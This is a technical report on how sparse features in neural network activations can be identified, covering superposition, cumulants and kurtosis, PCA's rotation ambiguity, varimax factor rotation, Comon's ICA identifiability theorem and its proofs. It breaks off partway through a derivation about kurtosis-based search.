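# Higher-order statistics and the identification of sparse features: what PCA, ICA and sparse dictionary learning can recover

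## Features, activations and the statistics used to find them

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model produces one activation per layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers who want to know what a network represents often assume that each activation is a mixture of simpler hidden variables, called features, such as whether the text is in French or mentions a dog. They can record as many activations as they like, but they have no list of the features and no labels showing which features were present on which input. They can therefore find the features only if the data meet certain conditions.

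Statisticians faced this problem well before language models existed. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces it to factor analysis, which explains a set of measured variables by hidden ones. In the signal-processing version, several microphones record people talking at once in a room. Each microphone picks up a different weighted mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. Most of the theory that now bears on neural networks comes from statistics and signal processing.

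### A linear model of activations

The usual starting point is the model

x = As + ε.

Here x is an activation with m entries, s is a list of n feature values, ε is noise, and A is an m × n matrix. Each column of A is the direction of one feature. A is called the dictionary. In independent component analysis, A is called the mixing matrix and the features are called sources.

Take a layer with three dimensions. Let the feature "French text" have the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the feature "mentions a dog" the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). On a French sentence about a dog the two features have the values 2 and 5, say, and without noise the activation is

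2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 · (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 4.6, 4.0).

An observer sees only the vector on the right. If the observer knew the two directions, they could solve for the values 2 and 5. Without the directions, they could write (1.2, 4.6, 4.0) as a sum of directions times values in infinitely many ways, and a single activation gives no reason to prefer one over another. Any evidence about the directions must come from how activations vary over many inputs.

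*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out the hypothesis that real activations have this form. A feature may be a complicated function of the input, but the step from feature values to activation is a weighted sum. The paper's main argument is that networks consist largely of linear maps, for which directions are the natural format. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a possible exception: reports that language models place the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, which a single direction with a single value does not capture. Several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer could also produce such a circle, so the case remains contested. In practice, the term ε absorbs everything the linear part misses, which may include real structure as well as noise.

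### Superposition

The model allows a network to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so the features interfere with each other. The two directions in the example above also overlap, with an inner product of 0.48, so projecting the activation onto the French direction gives 4.4 instead of the true value of 2. The extra 2.4 comes from the dog feature. With two features in three dimensions, a different linear readout can remove this error completely, but when independently varying features outnumber dimensions, no linear readout can remove it for all of them.

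Sparsity keeps the interference between features tolerable. A sparse feature is zero on most inputs, so two given sparse features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, are stored in a single dimension along the directions +1 and −1. The activation is then s₁ − s₂. A readout that treats a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second is wrong only when both are active, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.01 that is one input in ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A purely linear readout accounts for half of it, however sparse the features are, so the nonlinearity is essential.

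Small networks, at least, can learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained models to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them, with some features weighted more heavily than others in the training loss. A linear model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A second model was identical except that its output passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It did the same as the linear model when the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store additional ones along overlapping directions, at first in pairs of exact opposites like the +1 and −1 above. This establishes superposition for toy networks on synthetic data, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the result generalises.

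Individual neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things. Alone, this is weak evidence of superposition, though researchers frequently cite it as a sign. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only two features in two dimensions and they don't overlap. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) accordingly lists two hypotheses, that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions, the first of which could hold without the second.

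### Covariance, independence and cumulants

The simplest statistics of a collection of activations are the mean, which is the average of each entry over all inputs, and the covariance matrix. To compute the latter, subtract the mean (this centres the data) and average the product of every pair of entries:

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])],

where E denotes the average. The diagonal of the matrix holds the variances. For centred data the matrix contains all second-order information, meaning every average of a product of two entries.

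Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires that knowing the value of one variable does not change the probabilities of the other. Suppose a pair (s₁, s₂) takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) with equal probability. Both means are zero and the product s₁s₂ is always zero, so the covariance is zero. But the variables are not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. The dependence is visible in a fourth-order average, that of s₁²s₂², which is 0. If the variables were independent, it would equal the product of the averages of s₁² and s₂², which is 1/4.

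Averages of third, fourth and higher powers are moments, and for sums of variables they are clumsy to work with, because cross terms appear. Cumulants repair this. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, defines them as the coefficients κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … in the expansion

log E[exp(itX)] = κ₁(it) + κ₂(it)²/2! + κ₃(it)³/3! + κ₄(it)⁴/4! + …

for a variable X with enough finite moments. If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(it(X + Y)) is the product of the two separate averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Every cumulant of X + Y is therefore the cumulant of X plus that of Y. Multiplying X by a constant c multiplies its cumulant of order r by cʳ. Since each entry of an activation is a weighted sum of features, these two rules are what connects the statistics of the activations to those of the features.

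The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures asymmetry. The fourth is

κ₄(X) = E[(X − E[X])⁴] − 3 Var(X)²,

and the subtraction is there to cancel the cross terms. For a Gaussian variable the logarithm above is exactly quadratic in t, so all cumulants beyond the second are zero. A Gaussian has a mean and a variance and no further information to offer.

Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which does not depend on the units of measurement. It is easy to compute for a simple sparse feature, one that equals +a with probability p, −a with probability p, and 0 the rest of the time. The mean is zero, the variance is 2pa² and the average fourth power is 2pa⁴. The fourth cumulant is then 2pa⁴ − 3(2pa²)² = 2pa⁴(1 − 6p), and division by (2pa²)² leaves

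excess kurtosis = (1 − 6p)/(2p).

The excess kurtosis does not depend on the size a. For p = 0.01 it is 0.94/0.02 = 47, compared with 3 for the Laplace distribution, a common model for sparse signals in images and audio.

| p | Inputs on which the feature is active | Distance of ±a from the mean, in standard deviations | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 33% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 3.2 | 7 |
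| 0.01 | 2% | 7.1 | 47 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 22.4 | 497 |

The values in the third column explain those in the fourth. A rarely active feature has a small standard deviation because it is nearly always zero, so its active values lie many standard deviations from the mean, and kurtosis raises that distance to the fourth power. Features that are never negative behave similarly. One that equals a positive constant a on 2% of inputs and zero on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 45 and a non-zero third cumulant.

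In the first row, where p = 1/6, the excess kurtosis is zero even though a variable with only three possible values is not Gaussian. Forré uses this case to show that non-zero kurtosis is a stricter requirement than non-Gaussianity. He also objects to the common description of kurtosis as "tail weight", since the three-point variable has no tails beyond ±a but can have arbitrarily large kurtosis.

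### Three methods and what they return

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only the covariance matrix. It finds the direction along which the data have the greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to the first, and so on. It returns at most m orthogonal directions and the variance along each. People mostly use it to discard directions with little variance. Two data sets with the same covariance matrix have the same principal components, however much they differ otherwise. The covariance matrix determines a set of uncorrelated features only up to a rotation.

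Independent component analysis (ICA) needs the activations themselves because it uses statistics beyond the covariance. Its basic form assumes that there are as many features as dimensions, that there is no noise, and that the features are independent and non-Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the features can be recovered up to order, sign and scale. A typical procedure first whitens the data, changing coordinates linearly so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity, and then looks for the rotation that makes the new coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The output is a square matrix that converts an activation into estimated feature values. Its inverse is the estimated dictionary.

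Sparse dictionary learning takes in the activations and a chosen number k of dictionary columns, usually much larger than m. A dictionary with more columns than dimensions is overcomplete. The output is the dictionary together with a code for each activation, a list of k coefficients of which few are non-zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* traces the approach to Olshausen and Field, who used sparse codes for natural images to explain how cells in the visual system respond. On language models the usual form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer:

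z = ReLU(Ux + b),  x̂ = Dz + c.

The matrix U and the vector b turn the activation x into a code z. The matrix D is the learned dictionary, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all four to minimise the loss

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) ].

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the ℓ₁ penalty, which is the sum of the code's entries multiplied by λ. The entries are never negative, so the sum needs no absolute values. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. The columns of D have length one because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every entry of the code and doubling the columns.

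*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the effect of the penalty as competition, in which a code entry can be large only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty it adds. A known drawback is that the penalty also shrinks entries that should be large. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

ICA and dictionary learning have separate literatures but are closely related. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, a probabilistic version of dictionary learning differs from ICA only in having more components than dimensions and allowing for noise. The SAE loss rewards sparsity but has no term for independence, and sparsity alone does not establish that the columns of D match the columns of A. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call the entries of z "latents" and reserve "features" for the variables in the network that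 the latents are supposed to match.

### Identifiability

A statistical model assigns a probability distribution of the data to each setting of its parameters. The model is identifiable if different settings always give different distributions, that is, if P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂. Hyvärinen and colleagues use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so even infinitely many tosses would determine the ratio but not μ and σ separately.

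For activations, the parameters are the dictionary and the distributions of the features. Strictly, the linear model is never identifiable, because some changes to the parameters leave the activations exactly the same. We can reorder the features, double the French direction to (1.2, 1.6, 0) while halving the feature's value from 2 to 1, or reverse the signs of both the direction and the value. These ambiguities are harmless, so we call the model "identifiable" if the distribution of the data determines its parameters up to the order, sign and scale of the features. This definition mainly concerns the dictionary, because when there is noise, even a perfectly known dictionary does not give the exact feature values on each input.

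Identifiability is a property of the model and assumes unlimited data. Even when a model is identifiable, an algorithm may fail to find the true features because it has too few samples, gets stuck at a poor solution, or minimises a loss whose minimum lies elsewhere. Shi and colleagues report a mathematical analysis of SAEs in which the best possible solution matches the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. The opposite case, in which the features are not identifiable, is more misleading because the algorithm returns an answer anyway. An SAE trained on purely Gaussian data will still produce a dictionary, and a low reconstruction error does not prove that its columns are correct.

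Identifiability does not guarantee interpretable features. A correctly recovered feature may track a regularity of text that nobody has a name for. Conversely, people will label a direction "French" if it is close enough to the French one to respond mostly to French text, even if it is not a column of A. Identifiability still matters for interpretation. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider it futile to interpret the estimates from a model that is not identifiable, because other estimates with quite different meanings would have fitted the data equally well.

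## What the covariance matrix leaves undetermined

PCA uses only the covariance matrix, which determines the dictionary A only up to a rotation. A rotation generally mixes the features together, so PCA generally cannot recover them individually.

### The rotation argument

Take the model without noise, x = As, and suppose that the features are uncorrelated. The scale of a feature is arbitrary, so we can give every feature variance 1 and let the lengths of the columns of A absorb the difference. The covariance matrix of s is then the identity matrix I, and

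Cov(x) = A Cov(s) Aᵀ = AAᵀ.

Now let Q be any orthogonal matrix, which means that QQᵀ = I. Geometrically, Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The dictionary AQ has different columns but gives

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ.

The corresponding features are Qᵀs, because (AQ)(Qᵀs) = As. They are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, so second-order statistics cannot distinguish them from the true features s.

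In the earlier example, French text has direction a = (0.6, 0.8, 0), dogs have direction b = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and both features have variance 1. A rotation by 45° replaces these directions with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The new features are the sum and the difference of the French and dog values, each divided by √2. Both dictionaries give the same covariance matrix, with rows (0.36, 0.48, 0), (0.48, 1, 0.48) and (0, 0.48, 0.64).

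The covariance matrix determines a square, invertible dictionary A up to a rotation. If a second dictionary B satisfies BBᵀ = AAᵀ, then Q = A⁻¹B satisfies QQᵀ = A⁻¹AAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ = I, so B = AQ for an orthogonal Q. Counting unknowns gives the same result, because an n × n dictionary has n² entries but a symmetric covariance matrix gives only n(n + 1)/2 equations. The difference, n(n − 1)/2, is the number of angles that specify a rotation in n dimensions (*Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance*, 2013). This leaves one angle undetermined for two features and 294,528 for 768 features.

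### Three data sets with the same covariance matrix

In two dimensions the ambiguity is easy to picture. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sparse features, each equal to +5 with probability 0.02, to −5 with probability 0.02, and to 0 otherwise. Each has variance 0.04 × 25 = 1. Compare three data sets:

- a round Gaussian cloud, in which both coordinates are independent with variance 1;
- the sparse features on the axes, x = (s₁, s₂);
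- the sparse features on the diagonals, x = ((s₁ − s₂)/√2, (s₁ + s₂)/√2).

The three data sets look different in scatter plots. The first is a disc that thins out from the centre. In the other two, 92% of the points are at the origin and nearly all the others lie on a cross, which is upright in the second data set and tilted by 45° in the third. Yet all three have the identity as their covariance matrix. In the third, for instance, both coordinates have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

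| Data set | Variance in every direction | Average fourth power along an axis | Average fourth power along a diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sparse features on the axes | 1 | 25 | 14 |
| Sparse features on the diagonals | 1 | 14 | 25 |

Since the variance is 1 in every direction, PCA cannot single out any direction. The average fourth powers distinguish the two crosses, and the methods in the next section use this difference. For the Gaussian cloud, the average fourth power is also the same in every direction.

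### Gaussian features

Nothing can fill this gap when the features are Gaussian. The joint density of n independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1 is

p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2),

which depends on s only through its length. Rotations preserve length, so Qᵀs has the same distribution as s. The dictionaries A and AQ therefore give activations with identical distributions, and every statistic of the activations has the same value under both. More data only gives a more precise estimate of AAᵀ. Testing the candidate features for independence doesn't help either, because uncorrelated features that are jointly Gaussian are always independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this the "factor rotation indeterminacy", a name that comes from factor analysis.

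The problem arises as soon as two of the features are Gaussian, whatever the others are. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, construct a second dictionary explicitly for this case, and their construction also covers unequal variances. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussians with variances 1 and 4 and directions a₁ and a₂. Define u₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u₂ = 4s₁ − s₂. Their covariance is 4 · 1 − 1 · 4 = 0, and since they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. But

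a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = ((a₁ + 4a₂)/5) u₁ + ((a₁ − a₂)/5) u₂,

so the directions a₁ + 4a₂ and a₁ − a₂ explain the data as well as a₁ and a₂ do. The construction leaves the other columns of the dictionary alone.

All of this assumes independent samples. If the observations are ordered in time, the second-order statistics also include the covariances between x at one time and x k steps earlier. When the features are uncorrelated with each other at all lags, these covariances form the matrix ADₖAᵀ, where Dₖ is diagonal and holds each feature's covariance with its own past. After whitening, the eigenvectors of this matrix give the missing rotation, provided the diagonal entries of Dₖ differ. *Blind Source Separation* (2016), a tutorial on the signal-processing version of the problem, describes a method of this kind. The method works even for Gaussian features and requires only that they be uncorrelated,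 but it becomes unreliable in practice when two features have similar patterns over time. Tokens come in order, so these covariances could in principle be computed from a language model's activations. Ordinary PCA ignores the order, and so does the SAE loss, which is an average over single activations.

### When PCA returns the features

There is one case in which the covariance matrix is enough. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, state it for the activations of neural networks. If the features are uncorrelated, their directions are orthogonal and their variances are non-zero and all different, PCA recovers the features up to order and sign. For this result it is easier to give the columns of A length one and leave the variances free. Then

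Cov(x) = ADAᵀ,

where D is the diagonal matrix of feature variances. If the columns of A are orthogonal, this is an eigendecomposition of the covariance matrix. The columns are the eigenvectors, the variances are the eigenvalues, and eigenvectors with distinct eigenvalues are unique up to sign. The features don't need to be independent or non-Gaussian. Gaussian features qualify too, because the assumption of orthogonal directions rules out every rotation except the harmless ones.

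PCA cannot recover the individual directions of orthogonal features that have equal variances. If three orthogonal features have variances 4, 1 and 1, PCA finds the first and returns an arbitrary pair of orthogonal directions in the plane of the other two. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) point out in *σ-PCA* that roughly equal variances also cause trouble. Suppose two orthogonal features have variances 1.01 and 1. In a sample of 10,000 activations, chance typically produces a covariance of about 0.01 between them. The eigenvectors of the matrix with rows (1.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) are about 32° away from the true directions. With variances of 2 and 1, the typical error would be less than 1°.

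Rerunning the computation does not reveal this kind of error. Kanavati and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of real data are never exactly equal, so a solver may return the same arbitrary rotation every time it runs on the same data.

### Two features 60° apart

Orthogonality is the more demanding condition, and when it fails, PCA can be wrong even with unlimited data and well-separated eigenvalues. Place two uncorrelated features of variance 1 at 30° above and 30° below the horizontal axis:

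a₁ = (√3/2, 1/2),  a₂ = (√3/2, −1/2).

The directions are 60° apart. Adding a₁a₁ᵀ and a₂a₂ᵀ gives a diagonal covariance matrix with entries 1.5 and 0.5. These are its eigenvalues, and the eigenvectors are the horizontal and vertical axes. The values along the two principal components are

x₁ = (√3/2)(s₁ + s₂),  x₂ = (1/2)(s₁ − s₂).

PCA thus returns the sum and the difference of the features, up to scale. Neither component matches a feature, since each responds when either feature is active alone. More data would not change these two axes. The same holds for any two uncorrelated features of equal variance at an angle θ, with eigenvalues 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ. For the French and dog directions, the eigenvalues are 1.48 and 0.52, and the first component would measure "French plus dog".

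Unequal variances change the principal components but still don't align them with the features. If the first feature has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, still 60° apart, the first principal component comes within 7° of a₁. The second component must be orthogonal to the first, so it is 37° away from a₂. PCA can therefore appear to recover a strong feature well while getting a weaker one badly wrong.

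Correlation between features has a similar effect. Leemann and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most of the jack-o'-lantern images have dark backgrounds, so the features "dark" and "jack-o'-lantern" are correlated. Suppose two correlated features have orthogonal directions, at 45° above and below the horizontal axis, with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Their covariance matrix is again diagonal with entries 1.5 and 0.5. Two uncorrelated features on the axes with variances 1.5 and 0.5 produce the same matrix, and PCA recovers the feature directions only in this last case.

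The covariance matrix also can't be used to test whether the features are uncorrelated and lie in orthogonal directions, because every covariance matrix has a set of orthogonal eigenvectors and is therefore consistent with such features. PCA relies on this assumption, which has to be justified by other information and is false under superposition.

### What the covariance matrix still provides

Despite the rotation ambiguity, the covariance matrix determines the subspace that the feature directions span if there are fewer features than dimensions and the directions are linearly independent. This is because A and AQ have the same column space. For French and dog in three dimensions, the third eigenvalue is zero, and the other two eigenvectors span the plane that contains both directions. Noise of equal variance in all dimensions raises every eigenvalue by the same amount and leaves the eigenvectors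 unchanged. PCA can therefore find the plane even though it gets the directions within it wrong.

The covariance matrix also provides the whitening step. Write Cov(x) = UΛUᵀ, where U holds the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues, and define y = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀx. With as many features as dimensions, y is an orthogonal matrix times s, so whitening reduces the search from all invertible matrices to rotations. In the example with features 60° apart, it divides the components by √1.5 and √0.5 and gives

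y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

If the features are sparse, the whitened data form a cross along the diagonals, as in the third data set above. Whitening has made the feature directions orthogonal, so only one angle remains to be found. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) has a section on this point titled "Whitening is only half ICA".

Finally, of all projections of centred activations onto k directions, PCA's projection onto the first k principal components has the smallest average squared error, which equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Minimising this error can conflict with finding features. In the 60° example, the total variance is 2. Keeping only the first component, which mixes the two features, leaves an error of 0.5, while keeping only the true direction a₁ leaves an error of 0.75. Minimising reconstruction error with a single direction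 therefore selects the mixture over either feature.

The ambiguity extends to every method that uses the activations only through their covariance matrix. Such a method gives the same output for A and for AQ, so its output cannot be correct for both. One example is a linear autoencoder, which reconstructs x as Mx for some matrix M of limited rank. Its average squared error on centred data is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (I − M) Cov(x) (I − M)ᵀ, which depends on the data only through the covariance. According to Kanavati and colleagues, training such a network recovers the PCA subspace but not the principal components themselves, because any invertible change of basis inside the subspace gives the same loss. Further processing of the output cannot restore the missing information unless it uses the activations again.

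A sparse autoencoder's ReLU and ℓ₁ penalty make its loss depend on more than the covariance. The rotation argument therefore rules out recovering the features only when the data are Gaussian, in which case no method can recover them.

### Factor rotation and varimax

Psychologists encountered the rotation problem in the 1930s, when they tried to explain people's scores on many mental tests by a few underlying abilities. L. L. Thurstone, the American psychologist who wrote *The Vectors of Mind* (1935), thought that a single number such as IQ was too crude and that a person's abilities formed a vector (Deakin, 2012). In his method, each test score is a weighted sum of factors, which are the features of this report's model. The weights, called loadings, correspond to the entries of A. An analyst could rotate the factors and adjust the loadings without changing the fit, so critics, including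 Charles Spearman, objected that the individual factors meant nothing.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, recount that Thurstone answered by proposing the rotation that leaves the most zeros in the table of loadings, which he called simple structure. He plotted the loadings for each pair of factors and looked for "radial streaks", meaning points concentrated along two lines through the origin, with many points near the origin and few elsewhere. If the points instead filled a circle evenly, he warned, no choice of axes would be convincing. The streaks and the filled circle closely resemble the sparse crosses and the Gaussian cloud, respectively. By Thurstone's own account, his proposal met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

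Thurstone found his rotations by hand and eye. Computers later made it practical to use a numerical criterion, and the most popular became varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. Let yᵢⱼ be the value of rotated factor j in row i of a table with N rows. Varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

Σⱼ [ (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/N) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ²)² ].

The bracket is the variance of the squared values in column j. It is large when the column has a few large entries and many near zero. For whitened data the second term is the same under every rotation, so varimax maximises the sum of the factors' average fourth powers. On the sparse cross with features on the axes, this sum is 25 + 25 = 50 along the axes and 14 + 14 = 28 along the diagonals. On the Gaussian cloud it is 6 for every rotation.

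Statisticians nevertheless continued to treat rotation as a matter of convenience. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng find that modern textbooks repeat this result but still recommend rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret. Gorsuch, in *Basic Factor Models*, likewise calls the choice of simple structure "mathematically arbitrary".

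Rohe and Zeng argue that this view applies a conclusion about Gaussian factors to non-Gaussian ones. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that independent variables must be Gaussian if every rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They then prove that, with unlimited data, varimax recovers the factors up to order and sign if the factors are independent, have variance 1 after scaling, and are leptokurtic (have positive excess kurtosis). Enough sparsity guarantees the last condition, because any variable with a finite fourth moment that equals zero with probability above 5/6, but below 1, is leptokurtic whatever its non-zero values are. For a variable with mean zero that is non-zero with probability q, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[X²]² ≤ q E[X⁴], so the ratio E[X⁴]/E[X²]² is at least 1/q, which exceeds the Gaussian value of 3 whenever q is below 1/3. The stricter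 threshold of 5/6 also covers variables with a non-zero mean.

On this account, when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was informally checking a condition under which the rotation is identifiable. He looked for them in the loadings, where many zeros mean a sparse dictionary. Rohe and Zeng also apply varimax to the factor values, where many zeros mean that features are zero on most inputs. Sparsity in the factor values is the condition relevant to activations.

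One illustration of varimax uses 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recorded as a table of which of 102,660 words each article contains. Plots of the leading principal components against each other show streaks that are not aligned with the axes, and varimax rotates them into alignment. This is good evidence that the components are not Gaussian and that PCA alone had left them rotated. It is weaker evidence that varimax found the true factors, because there is no list of true factors to compare them with, and the streaks do not establish that the factors are independent.

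The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) show that, for factors with moderate tails and a fixed positive excess kurtosis, varimax fails to recover k factors when the number of samples is below the order of k² and succeeds slightly above it. For 1,000 factors, this threshold is on the order of a million samples. The number of samples they can prove sufficient grows without limit as the excess kurtosis approaches zero.

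## Why independent non-Gaussian features can be recovered

Varimax finds the missing rotation when the features are independent and have positive excess kurtosis, but a weaker condition is enough for identifiability. In 1994, Pierre Comon proved that with a square, invertible dictionary and no noise, independent features are identifiable up to order, sign and scale if and only if at most one of them is Gaussian.

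### Comon's theorem

An observer who does not know A can try different matrices W and inspect the output y = Wx. Suppose that the features are independent, that none is constant, and that at most one is Gaussian. By Comon's theorem, if the entries of y are independent, then each entry is a single feature multiplied by a non-zero constant, and every feature appears exactly once. The inverse of W is then the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns. The observer can therefore test W using only the activations, by checking whether the entries of y are independent. This test fails with two Gaussian features, because W can mix them by a rotation and leave them independent.

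Leemann and colleagues restate the theorem for directions in the embedding space of a trained image network and compare it with the PCA result described earlier. Unlike PCA, ICA does not require the directions to be orthogonal or the variances to differ. But it requires independence, whereas PCA requires only zero correlation. They consider independence a real restriction, because concepts often occur together.

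The features need not have different distributions, so a thousand features with the same sparse distribution are identifiable. They don't need finite moments either. Forré proves the theorem for features without finite variance, such as Cauchy variables, which have no covariance matrix.

### The proof

The proof rests on a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich published separately in 1953 and 1954. Take two weighted sums of the same independent variables,

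y₁ = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ,  y₂ = β₁s₁ + … + βₙsₙ.

If two weighted sums y₁ and y₂ of the same independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both is Gaussian. For example, s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ have zero covariance when s₁ and s₂ have equal variances. The sum and difference are then independent if s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian, but dependent if s₁ and s₂ are sparse, because they have the same absolute value whenever only one feature is active.

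Comon's theorem follows from this. Let y = Wx = Cs, where C = WA, and suppose the entries of y are independent. If column j of C had non-zero entries in two rows, sⱼ would appear in two independent sums and would have to be Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian feature therefore has exactly one non-zero entry in its column. When all features are non-Gaussian, every column of C has one non-zero entry, and since C is invertible, every row does too, so C only reorders and rescales the features.

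Now let one feature g be Gaussian. The other n − 1 columns have one non-zero entry each, in different rows, so one row is left over. The entry of y for that row is βg, with β ≠ 0. Suppose another entry were λsⱼ + γg. Its covariance with βg would be γβ Var(g), which must be zero because the entries of y are independent, so γ = 0. ICA can therefore also recover a single Gaussian feature, since there is no other Gaussian feature that a rotation could mix it with. The same argument shows that when several features are Gaussian, ICA still recovers all the others, and only the Gaussian ones remain mixed with each other.

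The theorem of Darmois and Skitovich is easiest to understand through mixed cumulants, which extend the covariance to higher orders. The mixed cumulant that takes y₁ p times and y₂ q times is zero if y₁ and y₂ are independent, and for the sums above it equals

Σⱼ αⱼᵖ βⱼ^q κ₍p+q₎(sⱼ).

Take two whitened features and rotate them by an angle θ, with c = cos θ and d = sin θ, so that y₁ = cs₁ + ds₂ and y₂ = −ds₁ + cs₂. At order two there is one equation, −cd + cd = 0, which holds for every θ. This is the rotation ambiguity again. At order three there are two equations, and after division by cd they read

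−c κ₃(s₁) + d κ₃(s₂) = 0,
d κ₃(s₁) + c κ₃(s₂) = 0.

The determinant of this system is −(c² + d²) = −1, so both third cumulants must be zero. Order four gives three equations for the two fourth cumulants, order five gives four equations for the two fifth cumulants, and so on. The argument divides by cd, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90°. For any other θ, every cumulant beyond the second must be zero, so both features are Gaussian.

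With n features, order r gives r − 1 equations for n unknown cumulants. Once r exceeds n, these equations force all the cumulants of that order to zero, provided that the ratios αⱼ/βⱼ differ. Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that a variable with only finitely many non-zero cumulants is Gaussian, so the features must be Gaussian. If two features have the same ratio, the equations show only that a weighted sum of them is Gaussian, but Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that independent variables with a Gaussian sum are themselves Gaussian. This sketch assumes that all moments exist. Forré's proof avoids the assumption by working directly with the functions E[exp(itsⱼ)].

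Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter proof that resembles PCA. They whiten the data so that A is orthogonal, suppose that the coordinates of x are independent, and show that A can then only reorder the features and change their signs. Because the coordinates are independent, the log density of x is a sum of functions of single coordinates, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal at every point. In terms of the features, the same matrix is ADAᵀ, where D is diagonal and its jth entry is the second derivative of log pⱼ at sⱼ, with pⱼ the density of feature j. For a non-Gaussian feature this entry varies with sⱼ, so at some point all entries of D differ. At that point, the columns of A are eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix with distinct eigenvalues, so they lie on the coordinate axes.

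For a Gaussian feature of variance 1, the entry is −1 everywhere. A single Gaussian feature is not a problem, because the other entries can differ from −1. If two features are Gaussian, their entries are always equal, and equal eigenvalues leave the rotation between those features undetermined, as in PCA. This argument requires smooth densities, which a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs does not have. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the proof also works with the characteristic function E[exp(itsⱼ)] in place of the density, so it can cover such features too.

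### Kurtosis as a criterion for the rotation

These proofs show that only one answer exists but not how to compute it. Checking every W for independence is impractical. ICA algorithms instead maximise a contrast, a number that is largest when a projection of the data equals a single feature. The simplest contrast is the absolute value of the excess kurtosis.

Let y now be the whitened data, so that y = Qs for an orthogonal matrix Q and features of variance 1. An observer picks a direction v of length one and computes the projection vᵀy. In terms of the features, this is w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ with w = Qᵀv, and w also has length one. The projection has variance 1, so its excess kurtosis equals its fourth cumulant. By the two cumulant rules,

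kurt(vᵀy) = Σⱼ wⱼ⁴ kurt(sⱼ).

The squares wⱼ² sum to 1, so the fourth powers sum to at most 1, and their sum reaches 1 only when a single wⱼ is non-zero. The absolute kurtosis of a projection therefore never exceeds that of the most non-Gaussian feature, and equals it only when v points along a feature with that absolute kurtosis.

A search that climbs to the nearest peak also ends on a feature. Write kⱼ for kurt(sⱼ) and tⱼ for wⱼ², the share of feature j in the projection. Moving a small share δ from feature j to feature i changes the kurtosis by

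2δ(kᵢtᵢ − kⱼtⱼ) + δ²(kᵢ + kⱼ).

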